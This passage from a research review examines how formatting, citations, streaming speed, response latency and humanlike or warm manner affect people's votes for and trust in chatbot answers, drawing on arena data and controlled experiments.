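These percentages are increases in the odds of winning, so the change in the chance of winning is smaller. In an even match, each answer has a 50% chance of winning, which is odds of 1. Raising the odds by 19% gives 1.19, and the chance of winning becomes 1.19 / 2.19, or about 54%. With the 11% increase from the full analysis, it is about 53%.

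However, small advantages can add up. If an answer exceeded its rival by one standard deviation in each of bold text, headers, lists and emojis, the figures in the middle column would multiply to odds of about 1.43 to 1, or a 59% chance of winning. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for combinations of formatting whose joint effect was larger or smaller than their separate effects would predict, and found no convincing case.

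Vocabulary variety had the largest figure in the full analysis. The researchers measured it as the share of distinct words within a 50-word window moved along each answer. This measure is nearly unrelated to length. Voters can't see variety at a glance, so they could only have responded to it by reading. They may also have been responding to something that goes with it, such as technical terms that make an answer more specific.

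Bold text was less strongly associated with winning votes in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the user voted after one question and 3.1% higher odds when the user voted after several. Perhaps people rely less on layout once they have seen how each model handles a correction or a follow-up question. The difference could also arise because users choose whether to continue, and those who do may have different questions or read differently.

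### Why the votes don't show that bold text persuades

Bold text, headers and lists tend to occur together, and longer answers have more of all three. The figure for lists falls from 16.8% to 1.7% across the table because the analysis attributes more of the shared pattern to other features. LMSYS found that length mattered far more than bold text, while bold text mattered slightly more in the French data. The two analyses scale the differences between answers differently, so their weights aren't directly comparable. *RSI Arena* estimated the weight of bold text at 0.223 in one stage of its voting and −0.007 in another, with wide margins of error. None of these numbers is a reliable estimate of the effect of adding only bold text to an answer.

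Good answers may also be better organised. In the French data, models that used more formatting tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.60). Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text was associated with 29.1% higher odds when they ignored which model wrote each answer, but only 11.0% higher odds when they accounted for the model. So a good part of the raw pattern comes from differences between models.

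Even the remaining 11% could reflect content. A model might write one plain paragraph when it declines a request and a structured page when it has a full answer. A voter who preferred the structured page would be choosing it for the answer, but some of that preference would appear in the statistics as an effect of the bold text.

Adjusting for style changes some models' rankings substantially. In the full analysis, 36 of the 116 models moved by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, turning on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

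If voters reward empty formatting, removing its influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of capability. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this against seven benchmarks that don't use arena votes. The broadest was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the ranking was 0.72 before adjustment, 0.70 after adjusting for formatting and 0.64 after the full adjustment. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation slightly on all seven benchmarks, although each difference could be due to chance.

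These comparisons are weak evidence for or against the adjusted ranking. Each covered only 10 to 38 models, and the one with the Epoch index left out GPT-5.3, one of the models that moved most. Mathematics and programming benchmarks also measure only part of what makes an answer useful to a visitor who wants advice or a letter. Still, there is no good evidence that the adjusted ranking is a better guide to capability, and Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing it alongside the unadjusted one.

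The votes also can't show whether formatting affects how well people tell true answers from false ones, because nobody marked the answers as true or false. But they give developers a reason to add formatting, and a reward model trained on similar choices can learn the same preference.

### Votes for answers with citations

Arena votes on citations have the same weaknesses. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on models that search the web and cite what they find. Answers with more citations won more often. The weight on the number of citations was 0.209, meaning that an answer one unit ahead on the researchers' scale had a 55% chance of winning an otherwise even match.

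Miroyan and colleagues took about 800 conversations and had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim next to it. Supporting citations had a weight of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, each corresponding to about a 57% chance of winning. Voters seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations nearly as much as supporting ones.

There are other possible explanations. An answer with many links may cover more ground, and voters also favoured longer answers. The language model may have misjudged some pages, which would make the two kinds of citation look more alike than they were. The choice of source also mattered to voters. Answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse, perhaps because some questions needed newer or more specific information.

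Citations alone may be less persuasive to people asking about research. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analysed human judgments from two collections of research questions, one of them from *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing models' answers about scientific literature. In both, people preferred answers that cited a wider variety of sources but had fewer citations in total. In the collection that wasn't from *SciArena*, they also penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. These preferences are hard to explain if readers only notice that citations are present.

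### Randomised experiments with links

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested the effect of adding links to an answer without changing its text. In their preregistered experiment, run in the spring of 2024, 4,927 US adults read answers that Google's AI search feature had written to nine search queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and climate change. One group of 814 saw the answers without references, and another of 785 saw the same text with clickable links. The remaining participants saw other designs.

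After each answer, participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy it was. The researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

Links raised trust by 0.09 points, about 1.5% of the scale's range, and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points. Both effects are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than the number of ratings suggests, because each person gave nine ratings. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled people between the groups, a difference in trust as large as the real one appeared about 3% of the time.

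For seven of the queries, Li and Aral also prepared a version with a bad reference. Each participant in the group with links saw three of these versions, chosen at random. Trust was only 0.02 points lower for answers with a bad reference, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and Aral conclude that links create trust even when they are broken or hallucinated.

Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that one bad link doesn't noticeably reduce trust. They replaced just one link in each answer, with a broken link in five cases and a link to an irrelevant page in two, and left any others unchanged. People might trust an answer less if all its links were bad, at least if they tried several of them.

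The paper's supplement describes a case in which links increased trust in a wrong answer. The query was about government policy to fight inflation. Google's answer included raising public spending and cutting taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article about how governments fight deflation. Readers could have found the mistake by checking the source carefully, yet this was one of only three queries on which people trusted the answer significantly more with links than without them.

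### Citations chosen at random

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, went further and replaced all of an answer's citations. Their 303 participants each asked ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT answered in up to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. About half of those who saw citations got pages that a web search had found for the answer, while the rest got citations from other participants' questions.

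Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant, which fits the idea that readers notice whether an answer cites a source but don't consider how much support it has.

Ding and colleagues report that citations raised trust even when they were random, but their figures support this only weakly. After allowing for age, education and other characteristics, valid citations raised ratings by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ratings varied so much from answer to answer that a gain of 0.13 could easily be due to chance.

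The design is better evidence than that figure. Citations appeared as plain numbers, and participants could see a web address only by hovering over one. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations. For the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same, so any gap between them on those answers must have come from chance or from something participants had noticed earlier. With valid and random citations combined, trust rose by about 0.4 points, roughly 4.5% of the scale's range.

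The slight delay while the website ran a search for answers with citations may account for some of that gain. The statistical tests also treated ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

Neither experiment compared correct answers with incorrect ones, so neither shows how links affect people's ability to tell the two apart. Both also took place in the spring of 2024. Since then, people may have become more suspicious of references after coming across invented ones, or so used to links that they hardly notice them.

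### Why would an unopened link be convincing?

A link can be evidence even for a reader who doesn't open it. Among people, a writer who makes things up has a reason not to name a source, because any reader could check it and find the fabrication, a risk an honest writer doesn't face. Willingness to cite is therefore a costly signal, like a carefully tailored job application.

A false citation can't embarrass a language model, so whether its links deserve trust depends on how the system produces them. If a system finds a page first and writes its answer from it, its answers may well be more accurate when they include citations. The website in Ding and colleagues' experiment instead wrote the answer first and then looked for pages on the same subject. Links added this way are little evidence that the answer is right.

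Ding and colleagues suggest social proof as a second reason. People are more willing to accept a claim when others appear to accept it, and a citation gives the impression that someone besides the chatbot has made it.

Checking citations also takes time, and the benefit is uncertain. In Li and Aral's experiment, people who had links spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made one extra click for every three answers. Those clicks could have been anywhere on the page, so we can't tell how many people opened a source. But six seconds isn't long enough to read an article, and the researchers found no sign that participants noticed the bad references.

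### Did checking make people trust less?

Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment gave lower ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. But they chose which answers to check, and may have been more likely to check those they already doubted, so the result doesn't show that checking corrects misplaced trust.

The researchers had predicted the result on those grounds, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work suggests that trusting someone partly means no longer monitoring them. A customer who trusts a mechanic, for example, doesn't watch the repair. On this view, checking a citation is a symptom of low trust, and the correlation doesn't show that checking also lowers trust.

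The same problem affects another of their comparisons. When participants had checked the random citations, the answers averaged 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Perhaps people saw an irrelevant address and withdrew the extra trust the citation had added, or perhaps they had doubted these answers from the start.

To separate the two, an experimenter would have to randomly choose which answers people must check, and include both valid and random citations. If checking works as it should, trust would fall when the source is irrelevant and hold steady or rise when it supports the answer. The experiment with the fictional model Theta is somewhat encouraging, since adding sources raised agreement with correct answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

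People might also check citations and still miss the problem. Ding and colleagues expected people who came across a random citation to trust the chatbot less on later questions, but found no such drop. Hovering over a citation showed only a web address, and an address on a well-known website can look like a reasonable source for almost anything.

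## Does the way an answer appears on screen change how good it seems?

The way an answer arrives on screen can affect how good it seems more than bold text or links do. On Compar:IA, the French arena, the same answers won 57% of decisive votes (votes that picked a winner) when the text appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once.

Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text piece by piece as the model generates it. Latency is the time a user waits for an answer to begin or to finish. A company can change both without changing the answer's wording, for example by running the model on faster computers, or by saving answers and showing one immediately when somebody repeats a question.

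### Three accounts of what readers infer

A fast answer may suggest competence, since a person who replies to a factual question right away usually knows the answer. According to *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), the designers of Compar:IA expected voters to see faster answers as more fluent or reliable.

People may instead take a slow answer as a sign of thought. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Justin Kruger and others in which people rated a poem or painting more highly when they were told it had taken longer to make.

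Readers may also give credit for work they can see. If so, it matters that the answer unfolds in front of them, and extra waiting adds nothing. The three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | Same answer shown at once instead of streamed | Streamed answer that takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed suggests competence | Seems as good or better | Seems worse |
| Delay suggests thought | Seems worse | Seems better |
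| Visible work earns credit | Seems worse | Seems no different |

A long wait might make an answer seem thoughtful but also annoy the reader, and these effects could cancel out.

### Evidence from before chatbots

The idea that people give credit for work they can see comes from research on websites. *The Labor Illusion* (2011) describes five experiments that Ryan Buell and Michael Norton ran with simulated travel and dating sites. Some sites showed their work while users waited, for example by displaying a changing list of the airlines being searched. People sometimes preferred these sites to ones that gave identical results instantly, an effect Buell and Norton called the labor illusion.

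The display seems to have mattered more than the work or the wait. As Chen and colleagues describe the experiments, users did not value the service more when it searched more sites. When the researchers showed the same work over waits of 10 to 60 seconds, people valued the service more with the display than without it at every wait length, but their ratings tended to fall as the wait grew.

Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) examined response time in seven studies with 1,928 participants, reported in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*. People judged an algorithm's predictions less accurate, and were less willing to rely on them, when they arrived slowly. The effect reversed for human predictions.

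Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by how hard the task seems. People take a slow response as a sign of effort from both humans and algorithms. Because they think prediction is difficult for humans but easy for algorithms, they expect effort to mean a better prediction only when it comes from a human.

If this is right, the effect of a delay should depend on the task. *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) reported the opposite result. The paper is about software that helps people make important decisions, such as whether to consider someone for parole. Chatbots answer both simple questions, such as what the capital of France is, and important ones, such as whether to accept a job offer, so the older research doesn't support a single prediction about them.

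### An accidental experiment

In March 2026, Compar:IA began storing models' answers to visitors' opening prompts so that it could save money by reusing them. When a visitor entered a prompt and the site had chosen two models, it did the following for each model:

1. It drew a random number to decide whether to look for a stored answer.
2. If the draw said to look, it searched for answers that the same model had recently given to the same prompt. The store kept up to five of these and deleted them if nobody used that model and prompt for 48 hours.
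3. If it found any, it picked one at random and replayed it. Otherwise the model wrote a new answer, which the visitor watched as it streamed.

The site's programmers wanted a replay to look like ordinary streaming, so they sent the stored text in about 15 pieces with short pauses between them. But a flaw in the server ended each pause as soon as the other model produced more text. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers to the same prompts. Visitors usually saw one side of the screen fill almost instantly while text was still appearing on the other.

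Chen and colleagues set the speed at random, so they could separate its effect from those of answer length, question difficulty and model quality. An ordinary comparison of fast and slow answers mixes these together, because long answers normally take longer, hard questions call for long answers, and reasoning models tend to be both slow and good.

The site could replay an answer only if it had one stored, and the public data do not record when a stored answer was available. Chen and colleagues inferred this from the logs. They found 11,699 answers that the site could have replayed, and it replayed 65% of them. Replays became more common in early April, probably because the site changed the probability of a replay. The researchers therefore compared replayed and new answers from the same model to the same prompt, and adjusted for the week.

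Several checks suggest these comparisons were fair. Word for word, 93% of all replays in the period matched an earlier answer in the data, and the rest probably came from conversations missing from the public release. Replays were only 1.3% longer than new answers from the same model to the same prompt. The draw was unrelated to the time of day and to how often the visitor had used the site.

### How much the replays lost

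The main analysis used 1,005 decisive votes. In simplified form, it estimated

P(left answer wins) = baseline + β × (R_left − R_right)

where R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a new answer, and the baseline depends on the prompt, the pair of models and the week. The estimate of β was −25.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about −34 to −17. In an otherwise even match, a replayed answer would therefore win about 24% of the time instead of 50%. By comparison, the French voting data on formatting linked a typical advantage in bold text to a 53% chance of winning.

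The effect across all conversations was much smaller, because most visitors never voted. New answers won the vote in about 11% of conversations and lost it in another 11%. Replayed answers won 1.5 percentage points less often and lost 2.3 points more often. Replaying an answer didn't noticeably change how many visitors voted.

The researchers also compared how the same stored text did when it was streamed to one visitor as a new answer and when it was later replayed to others. The 265 texts that received decisive votes in both forms won 57% of them when streamed and 29% when replayed. The 57% is probably above half because some of the competing answers were replays. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for that, the gap was about 30 points.

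Differences in content can't explain this result because the texts are identical. But the order in which they appeared was not entirely random. The streamed version usually came first, a median of 0.9 hours before the replay. The other comparison supports this one because its random draw guards against differences between the occasions, while using identical texts here rules out differences in wording.

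### Did voters think the replayed answers were wrong?

Compar:IA lets voters add labels to explain their choice. They were 21.0 points less likely to call a replayed answer complete than a new one, 12.7 points more likely to call it superficial and 8.0 points more likely to call it incorrect. The comparison of identical texts gave similar figures, including a 7.0-point difference for "incorrect", which is large for a label that voters used only about 6% of the time.

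These labels are evidence against the idea that readers take speed as a sign of competence, at least when text appears almost instantly. They are weaker evidence that voters believed the replayed facts less, because the labels were optional and voters chose them together with the vote. Someone who already disliked an answer may have ticked "incorrect" to justify the vote. Chen and colleagues suggest asking readers how likely a specific claim is to be correct before asking for their overall opinion.

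Nobody recorded which answers were right, so the experiment also can't show how streaming affects people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Streaming might help people notice errors if it helps them follow an answer, but if it only makes the model seem to work harder, it should make right and wrong answers equally convincing.

### Effort or easier reading?

Replayed answers, which appeared instantly, may have looked worse only because the answer beside them was visibly still being generated. Votes can't test this because they compare two answers, but visitors could also give a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. When neither answer was a replay, 5.6% of answers got a thumbs-up. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a new answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay. The contrast with a new answer therefore seems to account for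 about half of the drop.

The penalty was still 24.7 points after excluding prompts that mentioned time or current events, so outdated information explains little of it. Among streamed answers, the slower one did not win more often, so voters were not simply preferring whichever answer finished last.

That leaves two main explanations. Readers may think that an answer they watched appear took more work, as in the labor illusion. Or they may find gradually appearing text easier to follow and be more likely to skim text that appears all at once. They may also take an instant answer for a stock reply, which is accurate when the answer is a replay.

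Chen and colleagues propose an experiment to test whether readers prefer gradual text because it suggests effort or because it is easier to read. They would show readers the same answer either at a readable pace or mostly in one burst, and tell half of them that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model did. If this information weakens the preference for gradual text, readers were probably giving the model credit for effort. If the preference remains, ease of reading is the more likely explanation.

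The size of the penalty may not carry over to ordinary use. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers that the site could have replayed, and many were short questions or school exercises. Two models will usually give nearly the same answer to a simple question, so voters may have had few differences to judge besides how the answers were displayed. However, the estimated penalty was larger for long answers (48 points) than for short ones (19 points). Those figures have wide margins of error, and a more general test found no clear relationship with length.

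How the site displays answers could also distort the arena's ranking. If it replayed one model's answers more often than another's, the first model would lose votes for a reason unrelated to what it wrote. An arena could avoid this by displaying all answers the same way, or by recording how it displayed each one and adjusting for it, as some already do for length.

### Do longer waits earn credit?

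The replay experiment compares text that appears gradually with text that appears all at once. Chen and colleagues studied whether a streamed answer gains from taking longer, using 324,029 Compar:IA conversations from February 2025 to May 2026. The median answer took 20 seconds to finish.

They measured how much longer each answer took than usual for the same model and amount of text. Even so, some kinds of question might produce slower answers. The researchers therefore also used congestion, meaning how slowly the same model answered other visitors that day. A busy day for the model's provider lengthens everyone's wait but should have nothing to do with what one visitor asks. To estimate the effect of waiting, the method divides the change in the outcome on congested days by the change in the waiting time:

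effect of waiting = (change in outcome per unit of congestion) / (change in waiting time per unit of congestion)

The effect of waiting time on votes was not distinguishable from zero. Doubling the wait changed an answer's chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points, so a large increase is very unlikely but a moderate decrease is possible. In another version of the analysis, which ignored which model was on the left, slower answers lost slightly more often.

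Longer waits did make people less likely to continue. Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations, and doubling the wait lowered this by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from very long waits. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to ask another question than in the fastest tenth. In the next slowest tenth, where the median wait was 55 seconds, they were only 0.9 points less likely.

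Chen and colleagues found a similar effect of slow replies in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect users' chats. They studied 4.4 million replies, with a median latency of 6 seconds. Users sent another message after 39.2% of the replies. When congestion made a reply take about 2.7 times as long as similar replies, that share fell by 1.8 percentage points. The evidence was clearest for the older GPT-3.5 models and for replies later in a conversation. For GPT-4 and similar models, the effect of congestion was not distinguishable from zero.

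When both answers are slow, a vote can't measure the harm from waiting, because it only compares the two. But fewer follow-up questions don't necessarily mean that people were less satisfied, since the first answer may have been enough. The estimates also assume that congestion matters only because it makes people wait, but on congested days the models wrote somewhat shorter reasoning text, which could have affected the answers themselves.

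### When a pause seems like thought

In a laboratory experiment, a pause before the answer began made people think somewhat better of it. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, randomly assigned 240 people in the United States to wait 2, 9 or 20 seconds for the first word of every answer. After that, the text always streamed at 25 tokens per second. Participants used GPT-4o for three tasks, either creative ones such as writing a slogan or advisory ones such as suggesting how a coworker could concentrate at home.

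| Average rating out of 7 | 2 seconds | 9 seconds | 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtfulness | 5.76 | 6.09 | 6.11 |

People rated the answers less thoughtful after a 2-second wait than after 9 or 20 seconds, but waiting 20 seconds rather than 9 did not make the answers seem more thoughtful. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds (6.44) than after 2 (6.19). The wait had no significant effect on how much they said they trusted the information, and they sent about as many prompts whether they waited 2 seconds or 20.

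Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 31% believed the model was thinking or processing, about 45% said the delay made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical problem. One participant who had waited 20 seconds wrote that the delay "made me question if my internet cut off".

This result is compatible with the congestion results because the two studies changed different parts of the wait. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the streaming speed constant, while congestion lengthened the total time until the last word. A pause before the first word might suggest that the model is planning its answer, whereas slow text may just seem slow. The studies also used different measures, and a participant can rate an answer slightly more thoughtful without preferring it. The thoughtfulness gap was only about a third of a point.

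Laboratory participants may also have been more patient, because they were paid to complete the tasks and had no deadline, while visitors to Compar:IA could leave at any time. That could explain why waiting reduced follow-up questions on Compar:IA but did not reduce prompts in the laboratory.

### How fast should text appear?

Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman (2025), in *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy*, varied how fast text appeared on screen. They asked 297 people to imagine writing a story or a business text with an AI tool, then watch it add a passage. The researchers had prepared the passages in advance and randomly assigned a display style to each. Text appeared at 160 words per minute (a little faster than people type), 600 (a little faster than they read) or 6,000. Two deliberately odd styles showed the characters backwards or in random order.

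Participants rated each passage from −2 to 2:

| Average rating | 160 words per minute | 600 words per minute | 6,000 words per minute | Backwards | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable to read | 0.87 | 1.09 | 0.85 | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| Quality of the text | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.39 |

Zhou and colleagues predicted that the display would not affect judgments of quality, because the passages were the same. They found a small effect, with the highest ratings at 600 words per minute. Trust did not differ significantly among the three ordinary speeds, but it was lower for the two odd styles.

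The quality ratings do not show that 600 words per minute is the best speed. It scored only 0.06 points higher than the slowest speed, and although the paper reports this difference as significant, the spread of the ratings suggests that it could easily be chance. It scored 0.14 points higher than the fastest speed, a difference that is more convincing but still small.

The speed that people found most comfortable was also the one they rated highest for quality, which fits the idea that gradual text is easier to read. Many participants said they read along as the text appeared. Others took the pace as a sign of effort, and one said that slow text gave the "illusion that the computer is using more power". So this experiment does not settle whether ease of reading or apparent effort explains the ratings.

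The difference in method may explain why the penalty in the arena was so large. In the laboratory, participants rated one passage at a time, so a slight dislike of fast text moved the average rating by a fraction of a point. An arena voter has to choose between two answers, so the same dislike can decide the vote when the answers are otherwise close. The arena also showed the two kinds of display side by side, which made the difference obvious.

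In a study that Chen and colleagues cite, Fei Jin and Shuying Gong found that people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line, because they felt more immersed. The advantage was smaller when users needed to understand the content. Someone checking a contract, for example, may want the whole text at once so that they can jump to the relevant clause.

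Companies also have financial reasons to control the pace. In *Streaming, Fast and Slow*, Xiao and Yang (2025) designed a system that streams difficult passages more slowly and easy ones faster, so that a busy service doesn't spend computing power generating text faster than people can read it. They estimate savings of up to 16.8% and found no loss of user satisfaction in a study with 300 participants. They assume text can never arrive too fast for comfort, but the replay results and the ratings collected by Zhou and colleagues give some reason to doubt this.

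### Pauses in spoken conversation

A pause that seems thoughtful in a text chat can seem awkward in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality, including a hotel receptionist and a museum guide. A language model produced the characters' replies, which began 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds after the participant stopped talking.

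When the characters showed no sign of activity before replying, people found them less competent and less engaging after a 6.5-second wait than after a 1.5-second one, and were less willing to talk to them again. Afterwards, 31 of the 54 participants picked a character that had replied after 1.5 seconds as their favourite.

People usually leave less than a second between turns when speaking, so several seconds of silence suggests something has gone wrong. Written replies have no such expected timing, and a reader can look away while waiting. This probably explains why a 6.5-second delay hurt a spoken reply while a 9-second delay slightly helped a written one. The two studies also measured different things. Maslych and colleagues asked how competent a character seemed, and Tan and colleagues asked how thoughtful the answers seemed.

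### Do thinking indicators help?

Many chatbots show a moving icon or a message such as "Thinking" while the user waits. If people give credit for visible work, these signals should make the answer seem better, as the list of airlines did on the travel site. If people mainly want to know that the system hasn't failed, the signals should make the wait more bearable without improving opinions of the answer.

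The virtual reality experiment tested two kinds of signal. Some characters had a rotating icon above their heads and made a processing sound. Others touched their chin or the back of their head and said something like "Hmm, let's see". The icon had no significant effect on any rating. The gestures and phrases made the 4-second and 6.5-second delays seem shorter, but did not significantly improve ratings of the characters' competence or of the general impression they made. Even so, 35 of the 54 participants ranked the gestures and phrases as their first choice for future systems, while 12 chose the icon and 7 chose no signal.

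Written messages shown during a pause may work differently. Tan and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which the message "Analyzing your request..." raised trust and made the system seem more transparent. Tan's team left such messages out of their own experiment to test the effect of time alone. Participants saw only a pulsing cursor, but some still concluded that the model was thinking.

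Readers learn less about the work from a generic message than from the list of airlines, because the message would look the same whether the system was searching for evidence or had received too many requests. A display of the model's reasoning gives readers more to inspect, but both the content of the reasoning and the sight of the model working can influence them.

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers might slow some answers down, but they also warn that this could be deceptive. A user who mistakes an artificial pause for careful reasoning may trust an answer more than it deserves. They recommend telling users when a system controls the pace on purpose, or letting users set it themselves. The case for adding a delay is weak, because answers with longer waits did not win more votes in the arena data, and users asked fewer follow-up questions when the wait was very long.

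## Does a humanlike or warm manner make an answer more trusted?

In large experiments, making a chatbot seem more human did little to make people trust it more. A spoken voice made answers seem slightly more accurate, while a human name and the word "I" had almost no effect. Warmth may matter more. In one experiment, people agreed more often with a chatbot's wrong answers when its manner was warm. In another, models trained to sound warm gave more wrong answers.

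### What makes an answer seem humanlike

A chatbot might answer a cooking question with "The system found that chicken is safe to eat at 165 °F." A developer can make this answer more humanlike in many ways without changing the fact it states. The chatbot could write "I found" instead of "the system found", have a name and a photograph, or read the answer aloud. It could also begin with small talk about dinner, express a feeling ("I love roast chicken!") or show warmth towards the user ("It's great that you're being so careful").

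Researchers call these anthropomorphic cues because they encourage people to attribute human qualities to a machine. Real chatbots usually combine several, so it is hard to tell which ones affect trust. For example, in *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people adjusted a chatbot's personality with eight sliders and reported greater trust in it. They may have trusted it more because of a particular trait or because they enjoyed being in control.

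### Two routes from manner to trust

One explanation is that people apply social rules to anything that talks. Clifford Nass and others argued in the 1990s that people do this automatically, for instance by being polite to computers or applying gender stereotypes to them. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) starts from this theory. If the theory is right, people may trust a more humanlike chatbot more because they apply habits from human conversation, such as assuming that a speaker has some basis for a claim.

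The other explanation concerns warmth. According to a well-known theory in social psychology, people judge each other mainly on warmth, which is whether someone means to help or harm, and competence, which is whether they are able to. People may be more willing to believe that someone is competent if they seem to mean well. But a kind friend can be wrong about medicine, and a model's friendly phrases are even weaker evidence of what it knows.

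Research cited in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) found that a casual, friendly style made an adviser seem less professional, especially in fields such as finance.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that warmth, competence and cognitive empathy (understanding what someone feels) all predicted trust. Affective empathy (sharing the feeling) mostly predicted how people saw their relationship with the model and did not predict outcomes related to knowledge. A chatbot that writes "that makes me sad too" may therefore seem closer to the user but no better informed.

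### A face, a name and a friendly style

Reani and colleagues had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the United States, ask a simulated financial adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser recommended an investment. The researchers randomly and separately varied its picture (a photograph of a person or an image of a computer), its name ("David" or a code such as "bot#156") and its style. The humanlike style was friendly and included small talk, while the machinelike style was detached and procedural. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how human the adviser seemed.

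| Cue | Increase in how human the adviser seemed | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike style | 0.29 points | 0.18 |
| Photograph of a person | 0.20 points | 0.13 |
| Human name | 0.01 points | 0.005 |

Style had the largest effect, and the name had practically none. The researchers also measured cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is competent and reliable, and affective trust, the feeling that it cares. None of the cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on either kind of trust.

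However, people who found the adviser more human did trust it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues raise trust indirectly, by making the adviser seem more human. But they could randomise only the cues, not how human the adviser seemed to each person. Someone who liked the adviser for another reason may have rated it as both more human and more trustworthy.

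Even if the correlation were entirely causal, the humanlike style would have raised affective trust by only about 0.12 points out of 7. The experiment could easily have missed an effect that small, so it is good evidence only against a large one.

Although a humanlike impression raised trust in the adviser, people who found it more human rated its recommendation as slightly riskier overall. This was clearest among those who said they knew a lot about finance. The paper emphasises the indirect effect, in which higher trust reduced perceived risk.

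### A voice and the word "I"

Cohn and colleagues had earlier tested two other cues on 2,165 US adults. Each participant put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model, and everyone got the same facts. For half of the participants, a computer-generated voice also read the answers aloud. The researchers separately varied whether each answer began "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

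The voice made the system seem a little more human and its answers a little more accurate. It raised the odds of a higher accuracy rating by at most about 22%, a small effect compared with the differences between participants. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the system overall, how risky they thought an error would be, or whether they would check the answer elsewhere.

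The word "I" had no overall effect on any of these ratings, or on how human the system seemed. It made answers about medication seem slightly more accurate and answers about careers slightly less so. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" makes the system sound like an expert on medication but like someone giving an opinion on careers. They also suggest that people may have stopped noticing the opening phrase because it was always the same.

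These effects of "I" are less certain than they look. The paper reports a much narrower margin of error for the accuracy ratings than for the other two ratings, although the same people gave all three. If the margin were about as wide as the others, the effect of the voice would still be statistically significant, but the effects of "I" would be borderline.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,530 adults from four generations using the same cues. According to Google Research's summary of the paper, the voice increased perceived accuracy regardless of generation, while using "I" again had no general effect.

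The review *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites work by Cohn and others for the claim that first-person pronouns and emotional language make a model more credible. The 2024 experiment gives little evidence that pronouns have this effect. The word "I" may matter more when it introduces information, as in the experiment on hedges, where "I'm not sure" reduced agreement more clearly than an impersonal warning did.

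As with the financial adviser, people who found the system more human also rated it as more trustworthy, even though neither cue changed trustworthiness ratings. Researchers who only surveyed users' impressions would probably have concluded that a humanlike design builds trust.

### When humanlike cues backfire

*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people trust a chatbot more when it talks as they do. The study included 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. Each person watched two short videos and answered difficult questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. They could use the chatbot's suggestions, which were in standard American English for one video and in their own dialect or slang for the other.

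Speakers of African American English and speakers of Queer slang both relied more on the agent that used standard English than on the one that talked like them. The researchers had expected the opposite. Speakers of African American English also trusted the standard English agent more, preferred it and found it less frustrating. Speakers of Queer slang had no significant preference, and they felt more connected to the agent that used slang, even though they relied on it less.

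People may see a machine's imitation of a minority's speech as appropriation, which was the concern that led to the study. They may also expect factual help to be in standard English. The result therefore doesn't show that people would object to a chatbot with an ordinary casual style.

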